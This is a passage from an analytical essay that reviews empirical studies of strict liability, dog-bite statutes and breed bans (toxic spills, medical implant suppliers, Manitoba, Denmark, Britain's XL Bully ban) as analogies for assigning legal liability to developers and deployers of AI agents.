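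The published version, by Alberini and Austin (2002), likewise concludes that strict liability makes spills less frequent and less severe. The finding still calls for caution because its sign changes with the statistical method. Predicting a state's law from its characteristics works only if those characteristics have no other connection with its current injuries. That is doubtful for earlier injuries, one of the characteristics used, because a state with dangerous factories last year probably has dangerous factories this year. The states without strict liability also differed in ways that are hard to measure. Alberini and Austin suggest in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon* that some lacked the resources to deal with environmental problems or did not want to discourage business. And since federal law imposed strict liability everywhere, the comparison measures only the additional effect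 of state law.

The effect also depended on firm size. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no measurable difference. In negligence states, injuries were associated with the number of larger plants instead. Alberini and Austin see this as a sign that large companies may have moved dangerous work to small firms that had little to lose.

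They describe one such arrangement, in which Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone in 1973 and bought it instead from Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic in the neighborhood. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid. The case illustrates how a company can hand off a danger, but it happened before the Superfund law, so it doesn't show that strict liability makes the practice more common.

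Other evidence suggests that strict liability did not create many new small firms. Plants with fewer than 20 employees made up 67 percent of all manufacturing plants at the start of the period and 70 percent at the end, even though many states adopted strict liability in between. Alberini and Austin's 2002 article likewise reports that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Existing small firms may have taken on riskier work, or they may have done the same work as before with less care than their larger competitors, who had more to lose.

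Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that give companies more time to escape liability. A worker who breathes in a toxic substance may not fall ill for decades, and a small employer may have closed by then. When the law on such illnesses changed in the early 1970s, the rate at which small corporations entered hazardous industries changed substantially. Ringleb and Wiggins interpret this as evidence that larger companies were separating their assets from their dangerous work. Their comparison across industries cannot fully rule out other causes. Congress had just passed a major workplace-safety law, and new regulation can also change which firms find a dangerous industry profitable.

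Many harms from AI agents, such as a deleted database, become obvious within hours, so the company has no time to dissolve. Stolen data may surface much later. But a company does not need decades, a factory or specialized staff to put an agent in a subsidiary with no assets.

### Injuries at work

Workers' compensation is a much older example of liability without fault. At the start of the twentieth century, an injured American worker usually had to prove the employer's negligence, and could still lose if a colleague had caused the accident, if the danger was a normal part of the job, or if the worker had also been careless. During the 1910s, most states replaced this system with workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries at work whoever was at fault. More injured workers received money, and the average payment rose. But the payments follow a fixed scale, and workers generally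 give up the right to sue for more, so this is a limited form of strict liability.

Moore and Viscusi (1989) found that workers' compensation reduced deaths on the job, while Fishback (1987) found that it increased deaths in coal mining. The two studies made different comparisons. Every state had workers' compensation by the 1980s, so a study of that period could compare more generous benefits with less generous ones, but could not compare workers' compensation with the negligence system it replaced. The early coal mines allow that comparison, but only in one unusual industry.

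In separate research on the period, Fishback found that large coal employers limited the scope of safety regulation and weakened its enforcement. They also pressed for rules that inspectors would enforce against miners more than against managers. If this happened in the same places and years as the change in liability, some of the additional deaths may be due to poor regulation.

Another possible explanation is that the miners took more risks. Many worked with little supervision and earned more if they dug more coal, so better compensation for injuries might have encouraged them to work faster. Most strangers harmed by an AI agent have no similar choice. The gym customer who lost a place on a waitlist, for example, was not earning anything by taking a risk. The coal evidence may be more relevant to a business that lets other people's agents into its systems, because it gains from the extra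 customers and can decide how well to protect itself.

### Suppliers of medical implants

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. When its implants began to break apart inside patients, lawsuits followed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a large chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the process took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Meanwhile, patients with silicone breast implants were suing the companies that supplied the silicone.

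DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, and other major suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of those who stayed required buyers to promise to reimburse them for any claims and to prove in advance that they had the insurance and assets to pay.

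Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new technology by counting patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared implants with other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have reduced interest in them. After 1990, implant patenting was 36 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. Polymer patents did not decline significantly, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

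The main reason to doubt this inference is that something other than the shortage of materials may have discouraged implant research. Patients may have become afraid of all implants, for instance, or implant makers may have worried about being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American companies with foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers but served similar patients and faced similar legal risks. American companies' implant patents fell relative to their foreign competitors'. Some companies could also have moved their research from implants to other devices, but Galasso and Luo estimate that this accounts for at most 17 percent of the decline.

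Congress passed a law in 1998 protecting material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not estimate how many injuries patients avoided because products were safer or because some devices never reached the market, so the figure does not show whether the lawsuits did more harm than good.

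It is also unclear how much evidence this case provides about strict liability. American law already gave suppliers of raw materials substantial protection, and DuPont kept winning at trial. It left because defending itself cost thousands of times more than it had earned from the jaw implants, and because it could not tell how many more lawsuits would come. A negligence rule could cause the same problem if victims can easily sue a rich supplier and the supplier must spend years proving it was careful. Clear limits on who counts as an AI agent's keeper might prevent some such lawsuits, whether or not the keeper is strictly liable.

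Galasso and Luo also cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which greater liability accompanied more innovation. In the first, large American companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research relative to their size, although this may be because innovative companies face more claims. In the second, companies patented fewer medical devices in states that had reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors had less need for safer equipment. Similarly, making deployers liable might create demand for tools that test and contain agents.

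The effect of lawsuits can also be fairly narrow. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed leading medical device companies and the lawsuits against them. After litigation over one category of device, both the defendants and other companies in that category introduced fewer new products. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories, and the companies did not slow their patenting. Plaintiffs may choose to sue over categories already in trouble, which would make the effect look larger than it is. But companies whose research continues while their launches decline may be holding back products they consider too risky. If companies did the same with AI agents, the result could be a benefit or a loss, depending on which products they held back.

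### Well-funded developers and thinly funded deployers

Like DuPont, a large developer sells a general-purpose product to many smaller companies, some of which could not pay for a serious accident, and their victims would look for someone who can. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw from risky uses, since the harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are start-ups. Joint liability would make it easier for victims to bring claims against developers. A developer might then refuse to let agents in hospitals use its models, for example, if hospitals brought in little revenue but could expose it to large claims.

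But a developer has more reason to stay than DuPont had. It may earn a substantial share of its income from agents, and if it hosts the model, it can monitor how customers use the model and correct dangerous behavior. It could also require customers to prove they are insured, as the suppliers who stayed in the implant market did. It would then have a reason to check how well deployers contain their agents, because it would pay for the failures that insurance did not cover.

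For such a developer, the existing studies give little reason to expect much more care under strict liability than under a well-enforced negligence rule. The students in Jena took about equal care under both, and the spill data favor strict liability only after a disputable statistical correction. The case for strict liability therefore depends mainly on whether developers would look harder for unknown dangers and release fewer risky agents, neither of which these studies measured directly.

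If only the deployer is liable, a wealthy company can have a contractor with almost no assets deploy its riskiest agents, much as Allied Chemical left Kepone to a contractor. Making the contractor's liability stricter would not put more money at stake, but joint liability or compulsory insurance would. Jacob, Lambert and Garcia's experiment suggests that lawmakers should consider what each company can pay before deciding how to divide liability between them.

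## What is known about the effect of dog-bite statutes

Dog-bite statutes offer a closer test of the animal comparison than toxic waste or medical implants do. If strict liability makes keepers more careful, bites should become rarer after a state adopts such a statute. Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates this effect, either by comparing states with and without these statutes or by tracking one state before and after a change. The Wyoming Supreme Court kept the one-bite rule in 2003 partly because it could not judge what a stricter rule would do.

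### Bite rates under the two rules

The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Maryland, where legislative staff studied the likely effects of a stricter rule. In *Dog Bites in Maryland and Other States*, Devadas, Razulis and Shulman (2013) collected hospital and insurance figures by state and listed 21 states with what they called broad strict liability. They did not compare bite rates in those states with rates elsewhere, but their figures make this possible. The hospital averages below count each state equally, whatever its population. The last column combines one-bite states with states that have narrower statutes.

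| Measure | Broad strict liability | All other states with data |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays per 100,000 people, 2011 | 3.6 (16 states) | 3.6 (18 states) |
| Emergency visits per 100,000 people, 2010 | 96 (8 states) | 108 (5 states) |
| Average claim paid by the insurer State Farm, 2012 | $32,000 | $25,000 |

Hospital stays were equally common in both groups. Emergency visits were 11 percent less common under broad strict liability, as one would expect if owners respond to it, but this figure comes from only 13 states, and rates varied far more within each group than between them. Utah had 71 visits per 100,000 people and Arizona had 116, although both have strict liability. The gap also depends on how one classifies the states. Tennessee is in the last column, but Wisch and Conley include it among their 36 strict-liability states. Moving it to the strict-liability group narrows the gap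 to 98 visits per 100,000 people against 106.

Changes in record-keeping can shift these averages as much as any plausible effect of the law. Arizona's hospitals recorded 123 stays for dog bites in 2005 and 658 in 2011, while its emergency visits rose by only 15 percent from 2005 to 2010. Without Arizona, the strict-liability average for hospital stays falls from 3.6 to 3.1. Kentucky's emergency visits tripled in one year, from 1,168 to 3,674, probably because record-keeping changed. Devadas and colleagues warn that no national agency collects dog-bite data, that even Maryland's counties define a bite differently, and that some record-keepers may count a scratch as a bite.

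The insurance figures are no easier to interpret. State Farm paid only two claims in Massachusetts in 2012, although the state's hospitals had admitted 233 people with dog bites the year before, so the number of claims must depend heavily on how many homes the company insures. The average payment depends on local medical costs and juries as well as on the liability rule. In New York, which is not one of the 21 broad strict-liability states, State Farm paid $55,695 per claim, well above those states' average. When the Maryland researchers asked the insurance industry how broad strict liability affects the price of home insurance, one trade association replied that too many factors affect the price to identify the effect, and another had no information.

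### Why claims can rise when bites do not

The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, publishes an annual count of dog-related claims, compiled with State Farm. *Dog Bite Claims Soar in Frequency and Cost* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports the institute's count for 2024 as 22,658 claims at an average of $69,272, or $1.57 billion in total. *Dog-Related Injury Claims on the Rise in 2025* (Nibbelin, 2026) gives the institute's figures for 2025. The table also includes figures for 2012, from the Maryland research, and 2021, from Insurance Journal (2022).

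| Year | Claims | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16,459 | $29,752 | $490 million |
| 2021 | 17,989 | $49,025 | $881 million |
| 2024 | 22,658 | $69,272 | $1.57 billion |
| 2025 | 28,450 | $65,450 | $1.86 billion |

Janet Ruiz, the institute's spokesperson, described the latest rise as a 25 percent increase in dog bites, but the institute had counted claims, which include other injuries by dogs and exclude most bites. *Dog bites: still a problem?*, a survey of 9,684 households in 2001–2003, estimated that dogs bit about 4.5 million people a year, of whom 885,000 needed medical attention. The Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project, a federal-state data program, estimated 316,200 emergency visits and 9,500 hospital stays for dog bites in 2008. If visits were still near that level in 2012, insurers paid roughly one claim for every twenty visits that year. If victims became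 more willing to claim and the ratio rose to one in twelve, claims would increase by two-thirds even if the number of bites stayed the same.

Emergency visits for dog bites did not grow in the decade before 2020. Wyker and Gupta (2024), in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, report a national average of 112 visits per 100,000 residents between 2010 and 2015 and 107 between 2015 and 2020, while the share of households with a dog increased. Over a longer period, Bradley (2014), in *Dog Bites*, finds a 14 percent decline from the early 1990s to 2003–2012, although the two figures come from different surveys. The most serious bites may have increased, as Devadas and colleagues cite a federal report that the number of Americans hospitalized because of dog bites nearly doubled between 1993 and 2008.

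From 2012 to 2021, insurers' payments grew mostly because claims became larger. The number of claims rose by 9 percent and their average cost by 65 percent. Ruiz attributed the higher average cost to medical costs, settlements and jury awards. Since 2021, the number of claims has grown by 58 percent and the average cost by about a third. Higher medical bills cannot explain the increase in the number of claims. Victims may be claiming more often, and there may also be more dogs or more bites. The emergency figures end in 2020, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

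A dog-bite statute could increase claims while reducing bites. Suppose that dogs bite 1,000 people a year in a one-bite state, and 100 of the victims can prove that the owner was careless or knew of the danger. The state passes a statute, owners become more careful, and bites fall to 900. But 300 victims now have a good claim because they no longer have to prove what the owner knew, so insurers report three times as many claims despite the fall in bites.

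### Why an effect on bites would be hard to see

A liability rule can change owners' behavior in advance only if they have some idea of what the rule is. Many dog owners have probably never heard of either rule, though there seems to be no survey on this. Some who have heard of the one-bite rule may believe it gives every dog a free bite, and so overestimate their protection from lawsuits.

Insurance weakens the effect on those who do know. Nibbelin explains that home and renters' policies usually cover dog-bite liability up to a limit of $100,000 to $300,000, so the average claim of $65,450 costs the insured owner little directly. The owner might still pay through higher premiums, but dog bites account for only a small part of them. Liability of every kind made up about 4 percent of insurers' losses on homeowners' policies in 2010, and dog bites account for about a third of liability payments.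 This suggests that dog bites added about $12 to that year's average premium of $909. Even if a statute doubled the cost of claims, an extra $12 a year would not persuade many owners to take precautions such as building a fence.

Dog Bite Law's *Add a Dog Bite Statute in Every State*, which promotes model laws drafted by the attorney Kenneth Phillips, argues that the one-bite rule demands "little or no vigilance" from owners. But it also observes that the insurance company usually gains when the rule defeats a claim. If so, a dog-bite statute mainly moves the loss from victims to insurers. That supports the statute as a way to compensate victims, but it undermines the argument that owners will take more care.

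Insurers can themselves put pressure on owners, although they often wait until a dog has caused trouble. In June 2012, nine of Maryland's ten largest home insurers would not cover a home with a "dangerous" dog, which could mean one that had bitten somebody or been trained to attack. By September 2013 the number had fallen to six. Another insurer kept such customers but refused to pay for any further harm by the same dog, so in effect the owner was insured for the first bite only, even in a state that makes owners liable for it.

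Owners also have reasons other than the law to prevent bites. Dog Bite Law estimates that three out of four victims are relatives, friends or neighbors of the owner, and people don't want their dog to hurt someone they know, regardless of who would pay the hospital bill.

The legal difference between states is also smaller than the labels suggest. Victims can sue for negligence in nearly every state, and according to Nolo, dog-bite statutes almost always leave such claims intact. A statute therefore makes the most difference to owners who took reasonable care and had no warning, and they may have few easy precautions left to take. The statutes also vary in where they apply. According to Justia's *Dog Bite Law*, Alabama's covers only incidents connected with the owner's property, while Maine's covers all incidents except those on it. Owners who responded to these statutes would therefore take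 different precautions, such as a better fence in Alabama and a stronger leash in Maine.

Bite rates depend on how many dogs a state has, how people keep them, and how many children live there. Boys aged five to nine face the greatest risk of a bite that needs emergency treatment. Researchers who compare states without accounting for these differences could attribute a lower bite rate to the law when it results from an older population.

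### The study that would settle it

The best evidence would come from states that changed their rule after hospitals began keeping comparable records. California's statute, passed in 1931, is far too early. Maryland and New York are better candidates. At some point after 2013, Maryland began requiring owners to prove they did not know of the danger, and figures for its emergency visits go back to 2005. New York's highest court restored negligence claims against owners in 2025, and *The changing epidemiology of dog bite injuries in the United States, 2005–2018* (Tuckel and Milczarski, 2020) analyzes the state's records for most of the period when victims had to prove that the owner knew of the danger. Neither state adopted full strict liability, so each would show only the effect of a smaller change than a move to strict liability.

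Data from a single state would not be enough to show a statute's effect. Maryland's emergency visits for dog bites rose by 6.5 percent in 2008 and fell by 7.4 percent in 2010, although it had no dog-bite statute in either year. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of a statute that prevented one bite in twenty. Researchers would need several states that changed their rule, neighboring states that did not, and years of data from before and after. They would also have to check whether legislators had acted after an unusual rise in bites that might have ended without a new law. Research on toxic spills faced the same difficulty because the states that adopted strict liability were the ones with a spill problem.

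Two further comparisons would make the result more convincing. A statute gives owners little new reason to protect members of their own household, who seldom sue them, so it should reduce bites to outsiders more than bites to household members. A law about dogs should have no effect on cat bites. If hospitals recorded fewer cat bites too, a change in record-keeping or in access to care would be a more likely cause of the fall in recorded dog bites.

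Hospital records would not show why bites had fallen or failed to fall, so researchers would have to ask owners whether they knew the rule, had insurance, and kept their dogs differently. They would also need to count dogs, because strict liability might reduce bites by discouraging some people from owning a large dog. A cheap experiment could test whether telling owners about the rule changes their behavior. A city could enclose a plain explanation of the state's liability rule with half of its dog-license renewals, chosen at random, and compare later leash violations and reported bites between the two groups. If owners who received the explanation behaved no differently, ignorance of the law would not be the main thing limiting the rule's effect.

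### Leashes, licenses and dogs that have already bitten

Lawmakers can also tell keepers directly what to do, and fine those who disobey before anyone is hurt. Keepers control many of the factors that seem to contribute to attacks. Bradley describes a study of all 256 fatal dog attacks in the United States from 2000 to 2009. In 87 percent of the attacks, no able-bodied person was present to intervene, and in 76 percent the owner had kept the dog apart from family life. These figures do not show how much each factor adds to the risk, because the same might be true of many dogs that never hurt anyone.

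The most encouraging evidence on direct rules comes from Catalonia, in Spain. Regulations of 1999 and 2002 required owners to have every dog identified and made them responsible for its actions. Owners of dogs classed as potentially dangerous because of their breed, build or past aggression also needed a license, a psychological certificate, a clean criminal record and insurance for damages up to €150,000, and had to leash and muzzle the dog in public. *Decline in hospitalisations due to dog bite injuries in Catalonia, 1997–2008*, by Villalbí, Cleries and colleagues, reports that hospital stays for dog bites fell 38 percent, from 1.80 per 100,000 people in 1997–1999 to 1.11 in 2006–2008. In the city of Barcelona they fell 22 percent, which could be due to chance.

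The city enforced the rules with 1,400 to 1,700 fines a year for minor offenses, many for letting a dog off the leash in public, and about 50 more for serious ones. An owner who has never heard of tort law is likely to notice a fine of up to €600, which the city can impose whether or not the dog has bitten anyone.

The study had no comparison region without the new rules, and Villalbí and colleagues acknowledge that dog-bite injuries had also decreased in parts of North America and Europe. Five of the six researchers worked for Barcelona's public health agency, and the city's public health services helped enforce the regulations. The study also does not separate the effects of the individual rules. The National Canine Research Council's *Breed-Specific Legislation*, a page that argues against breed bans, attributes the decline to the general duties of licensing, confinement and control, and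 states that injuries did not decline further after breed restrictions took effect. But Villalbí and colleagues treat the rules as one package, and outside Barcelona, hospital stays kept falling until the end of the period. The package also included a liability rule and compulsory insurance, so the study does not isolate the effect of direct regulation.

University of Calgary (2021) cites dog-bite data from Calgary, Canada, to compare types of dogs, but this comparison does not show whether the city's rules reduced bites. Calgary approved new signs for vicious animals that took effect in January 2022, and its records from before and after that date could at least show whether bites fell.

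Multnomah County, Oregon, restricts individual dogs after an incident. It created a five-level scale for aggressive dogs in 1986, after a dog killed a five-year-old boy who had wandered into a fenced backyard, according to Willamette Week's *Dead Dog Walking*. In 2013–14 the county labeled 256 dogs "potentially dangerous" and four "dangerous". The "dangerous" label is permanent. The owner of a potentially dangerous dog must follow restrictions but can ask the county to lift the label after one or two years without another incident, depending on the level, according to Multnomah County's *Dangerous and Potentially Dangerous Dogs*.

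Bradley thinks restrictions are effective for dogs that have already injured someone. She argues that growling and other threats are too common and too often misunderstood to predict which dogs will bite. The National Canine Research Council, where she also worked, funded her paper. If she is right about threats, the one-bite rule has a further weakness, because courts often treat a growl as a warning that should have alerted the owner to the danger.

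To judge Multnomah's program, we would need to know how many dogs bite again under the restrictions and how many would have done so without them. Neither figure can be worked out from the number of labeled dogs. Even a low rate of repeat bites could partly reflect euthanasia, since the county euthanized 48 labeled dogs over several years from 2010, some for health reasons. Such a program also cannot prevent the first injury by a dog that nobody has reported. Similar restrictions might achieve more with AI agents, because a developer that hosts a model can restrict every copy after one incident, whereas the county has to deal with dogs one at a time.

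### Dog owners and companies

A person who runs one agent at home, as Andrew did, is in a similar position to a dog owner. He is unlikely to look up the liability rule before booking a gym class, and he may never cause an accident and learn of the rule that way. For people like him, the Catalan evidence somewhat supports direct rules, such as requiring an agent to ask before it changes other people's bookings.

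A company that deploys agents commercially has lawyers who can tell it the liability rule before launch. It may also run so many agents that even rare failures recur. Strict liability would then be a regular cost, which managers could compare with the cost of testing. The company's victims are also more often strangers than a dog owner's are, so it has fewer private reasons to protect them.

A finding that dog-bite statutes reduce bites would therefore be more informative about companies that deploy AI agents than a finding of no effect. If a good study found that the statutes reduced bites even among insured owners who barely knew the law, companies would probably respond to strict liability at least as strongly, unless they found it cheaper to move their assets out of reach. If the study found no effect, the reason might be owners' ignorance and insurance, so we could infer little about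 a company that has read the statute and pays for its own losses.

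## What studies of breed bans found

Unlike a dog-bite statute, a breed ban applies before a dog has hurt anyone. It covers every dog of the listed breeds or types, no matter how careful the owner is. AVSAB (2018), a society of veterinarians who specialize in animal behavior, points out that such laws ignore the individual dog's current and past behavior.

Unlike liability, a ban doesn't depend on whether owners can pay damages, and it can directly reduce the number of risky dogs. But it doesn't reward pit bull owners for being careful, and it gives owners of unlisted dogs no new reason to be careful. It also doesn't compensate people who are bitten.

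Breed-specific laws vary in strictness. In *Evaluating the prevalence and effectiveness of breed-specific legislation*, Trembath (2016) counted 945 American municipal ordinances that singled out particular breeds. Of these, 513 banned at least one breed, and 338 of the bans let owners keep the dogs they already had. The other ordinances restricted how people could keep a breed or only declared it dangerous.

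### Hospital stays and emergency visits

The best evidence in favor of bans comes from the Canadian province of Manitoba. Its largest city, Winnipeg, banned pit bulls in 1990, and 15 other municipalities later did the same. Researchers counted 838 hospital stays for dog bites in the province from 1984 to 2006. The rate was 3.47 per 100,000 person-years without a ban and 18 percent lower, at 2.84, with one. (A person-year is one person observed for one year.) The higher figure includes places that never had a ban, so the difference does not just reflect a fall over time. But most of those places are rural, and rural residents were more likely to go to hospital with a bite anyway. Within the municipalities that banned pit bulls, the rate did not change significantly after the ban.

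A more convincing comparison is between Winnipeg and Brandon, the province's second city, which had no breed ban. Before 1990, Winnipeg's rate of hospital stays was 1.29 times Brandon's, and afterward it was 1.10 times. Among people under 20, the ratio fell from 1.28 to 0.92. If Winnipeg's rates would otherwise have changed in proportion to Brandon's, the ban reduced hospital stays by about 15 percent overall and 28 percent among people under 20. The researchers also counted rabies treatments, which doctors also give after minor bites and bites by other animals, so a pit bull ban should hardly affect them. These rose slightly in Winnipeg relative to Brandon, which makes it less likely that hospital stays fell because people in Winnipeg were seeking less medical care.

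But Brandon had only about 40,000 residents. At the province's average rate, it would have had just over one hospital stay a year, so the comparison may rest on a few dozen cases in Brandon. The researchers also did not know how well Winnipeg enforced the ban, how many pit bulls disappeared, or how many of the injuries pit bulls had caused.

*Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* used a larger sample and found no benefit. It compared 48 zip codes in places with breed laws to 94 in places without them. From 2010 to 2015, there were 104 emergency visits for dog bites per 100,000 residents a year with breed laws and 99 without. After matching on the number of young boys, rented homes and households with dogs, the rate was 7.6 percent higher with breed laws, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the reported standard error, the true difference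 is probably between 3 percent fewer visits and 20 percent more. If the matching worked, breed laws in Missouri prevented few emergency visits or none. But cities may have passed these laws because they already had more attacks, and the matching did not account for earlier bite rates.

The findings from Manitoba and Missouri may both be right. In 2008, American hospitals admitted roughly one person for every 33 emergency visits for dog bites. A law that halved admissions would reduce emergency visits by only about 1.5 percent, too little for the Missouri study to detect. Breed bans usually target large or powerful dogs, so they may prevent some of the worst injuries while hardly changing the number of bites.

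Trembath's systematic search found only five studies that measured the effect of breed laws on bites. The two that tracked hospital stays for bites for more than a decade, in Manitoba and Catalonia, both reported lower rates with breed laws. But the Catalan rules also included licensing and leash requirements, so the decline there may have had little to do with breed. Trembath rated the overall quality of the evidence "very low", and the evidence on hospital stays one step higher.

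The remaining evidence is weaker. The table includes the other three studies in her review, a Dutch study that did not qualify for it, and a later Irish survey, *Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation* (Creedon and Ó’Súilleabháin, 2017).

| Place | What researchers compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | One emergency department in two three-month periods | 99 dog-bite patients in each | Parliament had already passed the ban before the first period |
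| Aragon, Spain | Reported bites before and after national restrictions | Urban rate fell from 18.6 to 6.0 per 100,000, rural rate rose from 71.8 to 73.1 | Urban fall not statistically significant, no allowance for trends |
| Canadian cities | Cities with and without breed laws | 1.8 and 1.7 reported bites per 10,000 people | Only 22 of 86 cities supplied bite figures |
| Netherlands | Bites at a single point in time | No estimate of the ban's effect | No earlier period or comparison region |
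| Ireland | Features of 140 bites by listed and unlisted breeds | No estimate of the law's effect | Volunteers answered an advertised survey |

Campaigners often present this evidence as more conclusive than it is. The National Canine Research Council's *World-Wide Failure of Breed Specific Legislation* cites the 2008 repeal of the Netherlands' 15-year-old pit bull ban as proof that such bans fail. The Missouri study, by staff of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, an animal-welfare charity, cites research from six countries as showing that breed laws did not reduce serious injuries, but leaves out the hospital studies from Manitoba and Catalonia. DogsBite.org, on the other side, supports victims and counts fatal attacks. Its founder started the site four months after a dog attacked her, according to AVMA's *The dangerous dog debate* (2017). A count of deaths can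 show which dogs people blame, but not whether a ban would have saved anyone.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

In 2010, Denmark banned the breeding, import and new ownership of 13 breeds. Existing owners had to have pit bull terriers and Tosas put down, and to muzzle and leash dogs of the other 11 breeds in public. Nilson, Damsager and colleagues examined 13 and a half years of emergency records from Odense in *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (2018). The hospital treated an average of 103 bites every six months before the law and 87 afterward, a statistically significant fall of 15 percent.

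Where the bites happened casts doubt on whether the law caused the decline. Bites in private places, where the muzzle and leash rules did not apply, fell by 18 percent. Bites in public fell by only 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Bites in Odense may already have been declining, as many kinds of injury tend to over time. The researchers therefore used the trend before 2010 to predict how many bites there would have been without the law. Bites in private places were 7.5 percent below this prediction and bites in public were 22 percent above it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

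Nilson and colleagues conclude that the law seems to have had no effect, but their uncertainty ranges are too wide to support that conclusion. The range for bites in private places runs from a 49 percent fall to a 56 percent rise, and the range for bites in public places runs from a 36 percent fall to a 105 percent rise. The law could therefore have prevented a third of bites in public places. The researchers estimate that detecting a 10 percent reduction would take at least 20 years of data, even in a simple comparison with no underlying trend.

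The problem is worse for serious injuries because they are rare. A city of 600,000 people with three hospital stays per 100,000 residents would have about 18 a year. If a ban prevented one in ten, the average would fall to about 16, but chance alone often moves the yearly count up or down by four. The Scottish study counted more injuries because it included minor ones, with 99 before the law and 99 after. Even those counts are consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. Only three of its patients needed referral to a specialist, one before the law and two after.

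Timing can distort the comparison in either direction. A ban that follows an unusually bad year looks more effective than it is, because bites would probably have fallen anyway. But if people stop buying a breed as soon as politicians propose a ban, some of its effect appears in the "before" figures. Trembath adds that a ban that lets owners keep their existing dogs may need ten years or more to show its full effect.

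### Britain's ban on XL Bullies

Britain has banned four types of dog, including the pit bull terrier, since 1991. In February 2024 it became illegal in England and Wales to own an XL Bully, a large, muscular type of dog, without a certificate of exemption. Scotland and Northern Ireland later adopted similar rules. Owners with a certificate must muzzle and leash the dog in public. They also needed liability insurance at first, but the veterinary charity PDSA (2026) reports that the government dropped this condition from July 2026.

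Recorded attacks did not fall in the first year of the ban. BBC's *Dog attacks are still rising* reports 31,920 attacks on people in England and Wales in 2024, 2 percent more than in 2023, although three police forces did not supply usable figures. Countryfile's *Two years on* reports 32,568 offences, a rise of 4 percent. For 2025, LBC reports 29,400 offences in which an out-of-control dog caused injury. This lower number is not evidence that the ban had begun to work, because it comes from a separate set of police figures that goes back to 2020 and that LBC describes as still rising.

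According to the BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?*, official figures do not break down attacks or deaths by type of dog, so these totals don't show how many attacks XL Bullies caused. XL Bullies could be hurting fewer people while other dogs hurt more. Many XL Bullies also remained after the ban. The government expected owners to register about 10,000, but 57,000 were on the list by late 2025, and some owners had never registered theirs.

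The police have given mixed accounts of the XL Bully ban. In its early 2025 statement *500% increase in police costs for dealing with dangerous dogs*, the National Police Chiefs' Council said that the ban had "undoubtedly" driven down attacks. But police chiefs also admitted that a reduction might take several years to appear, according to The Independent's *XL Bully ban will cost £25 million in vet and kennel fees*. Vivien Lees, a plastic surgeon in Manchester, told the BBC that some of the worst injuries had become less common, as she remembers happening after the 1991 ban. Her impression fits the possibility that bans mainly prevent severe injuries, but it is one surgeon's experience, and hospital records do not identify the breed.

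*XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*, a 2025 report by the Animal Sentience Committee, which advises the British government, criticizes the "evidence void" behind the policy. It supports investigating bites somewhat as a coroner investigates deaths, and suggests taking measurements and DNA from the dogs involved. Webb (2026), in *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny*, reported that in April 2026 the government still defended the ban but admitted that continuing attacks showed a need for further action.

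### How many dogs a ban must remove

Opponents of breed bans also argue that a ban must remove a very large number of dogs to prevent a single injury. This argument comes from *Use of a number-needed-to-ban calculation* (Patronek, Slater and Marder, 2010), which adapts a measure from medicine, the number of patients who must take a drug for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. Patronek then worked at a center for shelter dogs in Boston. According to the blog Dog Zombie (2010), the paper found that a community would have to ban 5,128 dogs to prevent one emergency visit in a year, 30,663 to prevent one reconstructive operation, and 109,495 to prevent one hospital stay.

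The calculation needs three figures: the number of dogs of the banned breed (D), the number of injuries a year from all dogs (V), and the share of those injuries that the breed causes (s). The number of dogs to remove for each injury prevented is then

D ÷ (V × s)

Suppose a city of 100,000 people has 100 emergency visits for dog bites a year, and a breed with 2,000 dogs in the city causes 15 percent of them. Removing all 2,000 dogs would prevent 15 visits a year, or one for every 133 dogs removed.

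The Missouri study also assumes that the banned breed causes 15 percent of bites, but its result is 6,667 dogs. That is 100,000 residents divided by 15 visits, so it appears to be the number of residents per visit, which equals the number of dogs only if the city has one banned dog for every resident. The figure of 5,128 fits the same formula if there are 130 visits per 100,000 residents, so it may contain the same mistake. The match does not prove this, because the National Canine Research Council describes the calculation as also using estimates of breed populations.

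The city would have to remove more dogs to prevent a serious injury. If it has three hospital stays a year and the breed again causes 15 percent of them, it would have to remove about 4,400 dogs of that breed to prevent one stay a year. That is more than the city has, but still far fewer than 109,495. If the breed caused 30 percent of the hospital stays because its bites were more severe, the number would be about 2,200.

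Owners who lose a dog may get another, which can also bite. Suppose the example city has 25,000 dogs. The 23,000 unlisted dogs cause 85 emergency visits a year, so 2,000 replacements that bite at the same rate would cause about seven. The ban would then prevent eight visits instead of 15, and the number of dogs removed for each visit prevented would nearly double, to about 260.

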